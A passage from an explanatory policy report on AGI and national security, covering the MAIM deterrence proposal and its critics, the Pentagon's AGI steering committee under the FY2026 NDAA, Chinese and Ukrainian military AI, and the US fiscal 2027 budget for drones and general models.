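- instability, as countries react to what they fear others are about to achieve.

Being first to develop advanced AI matters most if the technology produces a wonder weapon. It does little to stop a terrorist from misusing a model that anyone can download, and a race to be first makes instability worse. Mitre and Predd also observe that in past military revolutions, adopting a technology well often mattered more than making the breakthrough first. Britain, for example, was first to use tanks in battle, but Germany used them better in 1940.

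The argument for lasting dominance is really about superintelligence, or a specialised superhuman system for something like cyber attack, although it is framed in terms of AGI. A system at the level of the median human would be unlikely to produce wonder weapons unless it was deployed in enormous numbers. A government that believed the argument would therefore have little reason to treat AGI as a goal in itself.

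#### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, accepts that superintelligence could bring lasting dominance but opposes a Manhattan Project to build it. It argues that rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Since every great power can do this to the others, none could safely seek dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

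For this to work, a country must be able to see a rival's project, recognise when it becomes dangerous, stop it, and avoid starting a wider war. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, there would be about a 41% chance that all four held. A government that expected to win permanent dominance might accept those odds and race anyway.

Critics have disputed several of these conditions. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies would have to infer progress from signs such as chips and electricity use. They could miss a cheap improvement in algorithms, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for supremacy. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear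 power threatens to retaliate after an attack everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a country has to strike first, based on its own guess about what a rival's computers are doing.

When to strike is also unclear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI that does AI research without people, which they call "intelligence recursion". But if AI's share of a company's research rises from 30% to 60% and then 90%, there is no obvious month in which to attack. The proposal may still describe how frightened governments would behave, which would be a good reason to agree on limits early. Wang joined Meta that summer to lead its superintelligence laboratory.

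### AGI in American defence law

Congress has taken up AGI more cautiously. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (US Senate, 2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. The bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, and distinguished it from narrow systems built for specific tasks. The word "potential" makes this definition very loose, because a supporter of almost any large language model could claim that the model meets it.

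The provision for the committee became law that December as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) removes AGI from the committee's name and still uses the term, but no longer defines it.

| Subject | Rounds's bill | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | Yes | None |
| Systems to plan for | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI |
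| Strategy | Adoption of AGI | Adoption, governance and oversight of "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Special funding | Purchase commitments, loans or loan guarantees | Broad estimates of the resources needed |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails, plus an assessment of how people could override AI |

The law directs the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, whoever builds it, and to monitor whether adversaries pursue it. It doesn't direct anyone to build AGI and doesn't mention superintelligence. Dropping the definition makes sense for a planning committee, which doesn't need to decide whether a particular system qualifies as AGI. For example, the committee could study GPT-6 Astra, which is more advanced than any system that existed when Congress passed the law, without settling whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

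Congress gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee and until January 31, 2027 to report, with an unclassified part for the public. The report should be the first real evidence of what the committee has achieved. The law expires at the end of 2027. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals from a group that supports veterans in Congress, would go further by adding China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military.

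### China and Ukraine

China's military has its own sequence of three kinds of warfare: mechanised, "informatised" and "intelligentised". The first relies on vehicles and firepower, the second on sensors and networks, and the third on AI for tasks such as command decisions and the control of unmanned systems. China's 2019 defence white paper describes intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In 2020 the Communist Party called for the integrated development of all three, so the sequence is partly a list of goals to pursue at once, and the military should work on AI while it is still buying ships and connecting its radars.

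An army could have intelligentised forces without AGI, by using many narrow systems, a general model in its headquarters, or both. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an older version of Llama, Meta's downloadable general model, to gather and process intelligence. This research does not show whether the army uses such models, and China's published defence budget does not separate AI from other equipment.

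Ukraine has much more urgent needs. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian companies have developed software that can complete the last part of a flight alone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS writes in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that developers train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips. By her account, the software raises the share of successful missions from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A country that can gain this much from a narrow program, and needs it within weeks, has little reason to wait for a more general one.

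Ukraine also wants general AI for its government. It will build the national language model it announced in 2025 on Gemma, a family of models that Google lets anyone download.

### What the budgets can show

The American budget request for fiscal 2027 seems to favour narrow systems overwhelmingly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that $54.6 billion of the $75 billion for drones and defences against them would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million the year before. The group's funding would rise about 240-fold. By contrast, the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, and similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI brought the maximum total to $800 million.

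The comparison is misleading. Task & Purpose reports that the group's new budget, totalling $53.6 billion, brings together work on unmanned systems from across the department, including procurement, training and maintenance. Much of the apparent increase may therefore be existing work under a new heading. The money would also pay for airframes, batteries and spare parts as well as software, and some drones have very little AI in them. The budget was also only a request, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that most of the money depended on a separate budget bill.

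Another part of the request makes no distinction between narrow and general AI. DefenseScoop (2026) describes a group of "presidential priorities" that includes drones, missile defence, AI and data infrastructure, and the defence industry. A data centre in this group might train a narrow program to recognise vehicles or run a general model for office staff.

The low figure for general models is also a poor measure of how much the military values them, because others pay for most of their development, whereas the military usually pays the whole cost of a drone. Even the full $800 million for the four agreements is about 0.1% of the $740 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Hegseth's strategy describes private investment as an American advantage that the military should exploit.

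Defence priorities determine the development goals for narrow systems used in the field. Armed forces set the task, pay for the equipment and reject what fails. For general models, they mostly adapt what companies already sell, and the 30-day rule makes this explicit by tying the Pentagon's timetable to the date of a model's public release. The military still influences these products to a limited extent. Anthropic made a special version of Claude for national security users, and the demand for "any lawful use" affects the terms that every supplier offers.

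There is no comparable evidence that the Pentagon is trying to build superintelligence. The unclassified strategy mentions neither superintelligence nor AGI. The strategy also has a classified annex, so a secret project is possible. But a project on the scale of those at the leading companies would need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the same engineers, so it would be hard to hide for long.

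The government could take a larger part in directing AI development. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed that he was willing to consider forcing a company to comply, but he wanted Anthropic to hand over a model it had already built, on his terms. To direct development, he would have to tell a company what to build next.
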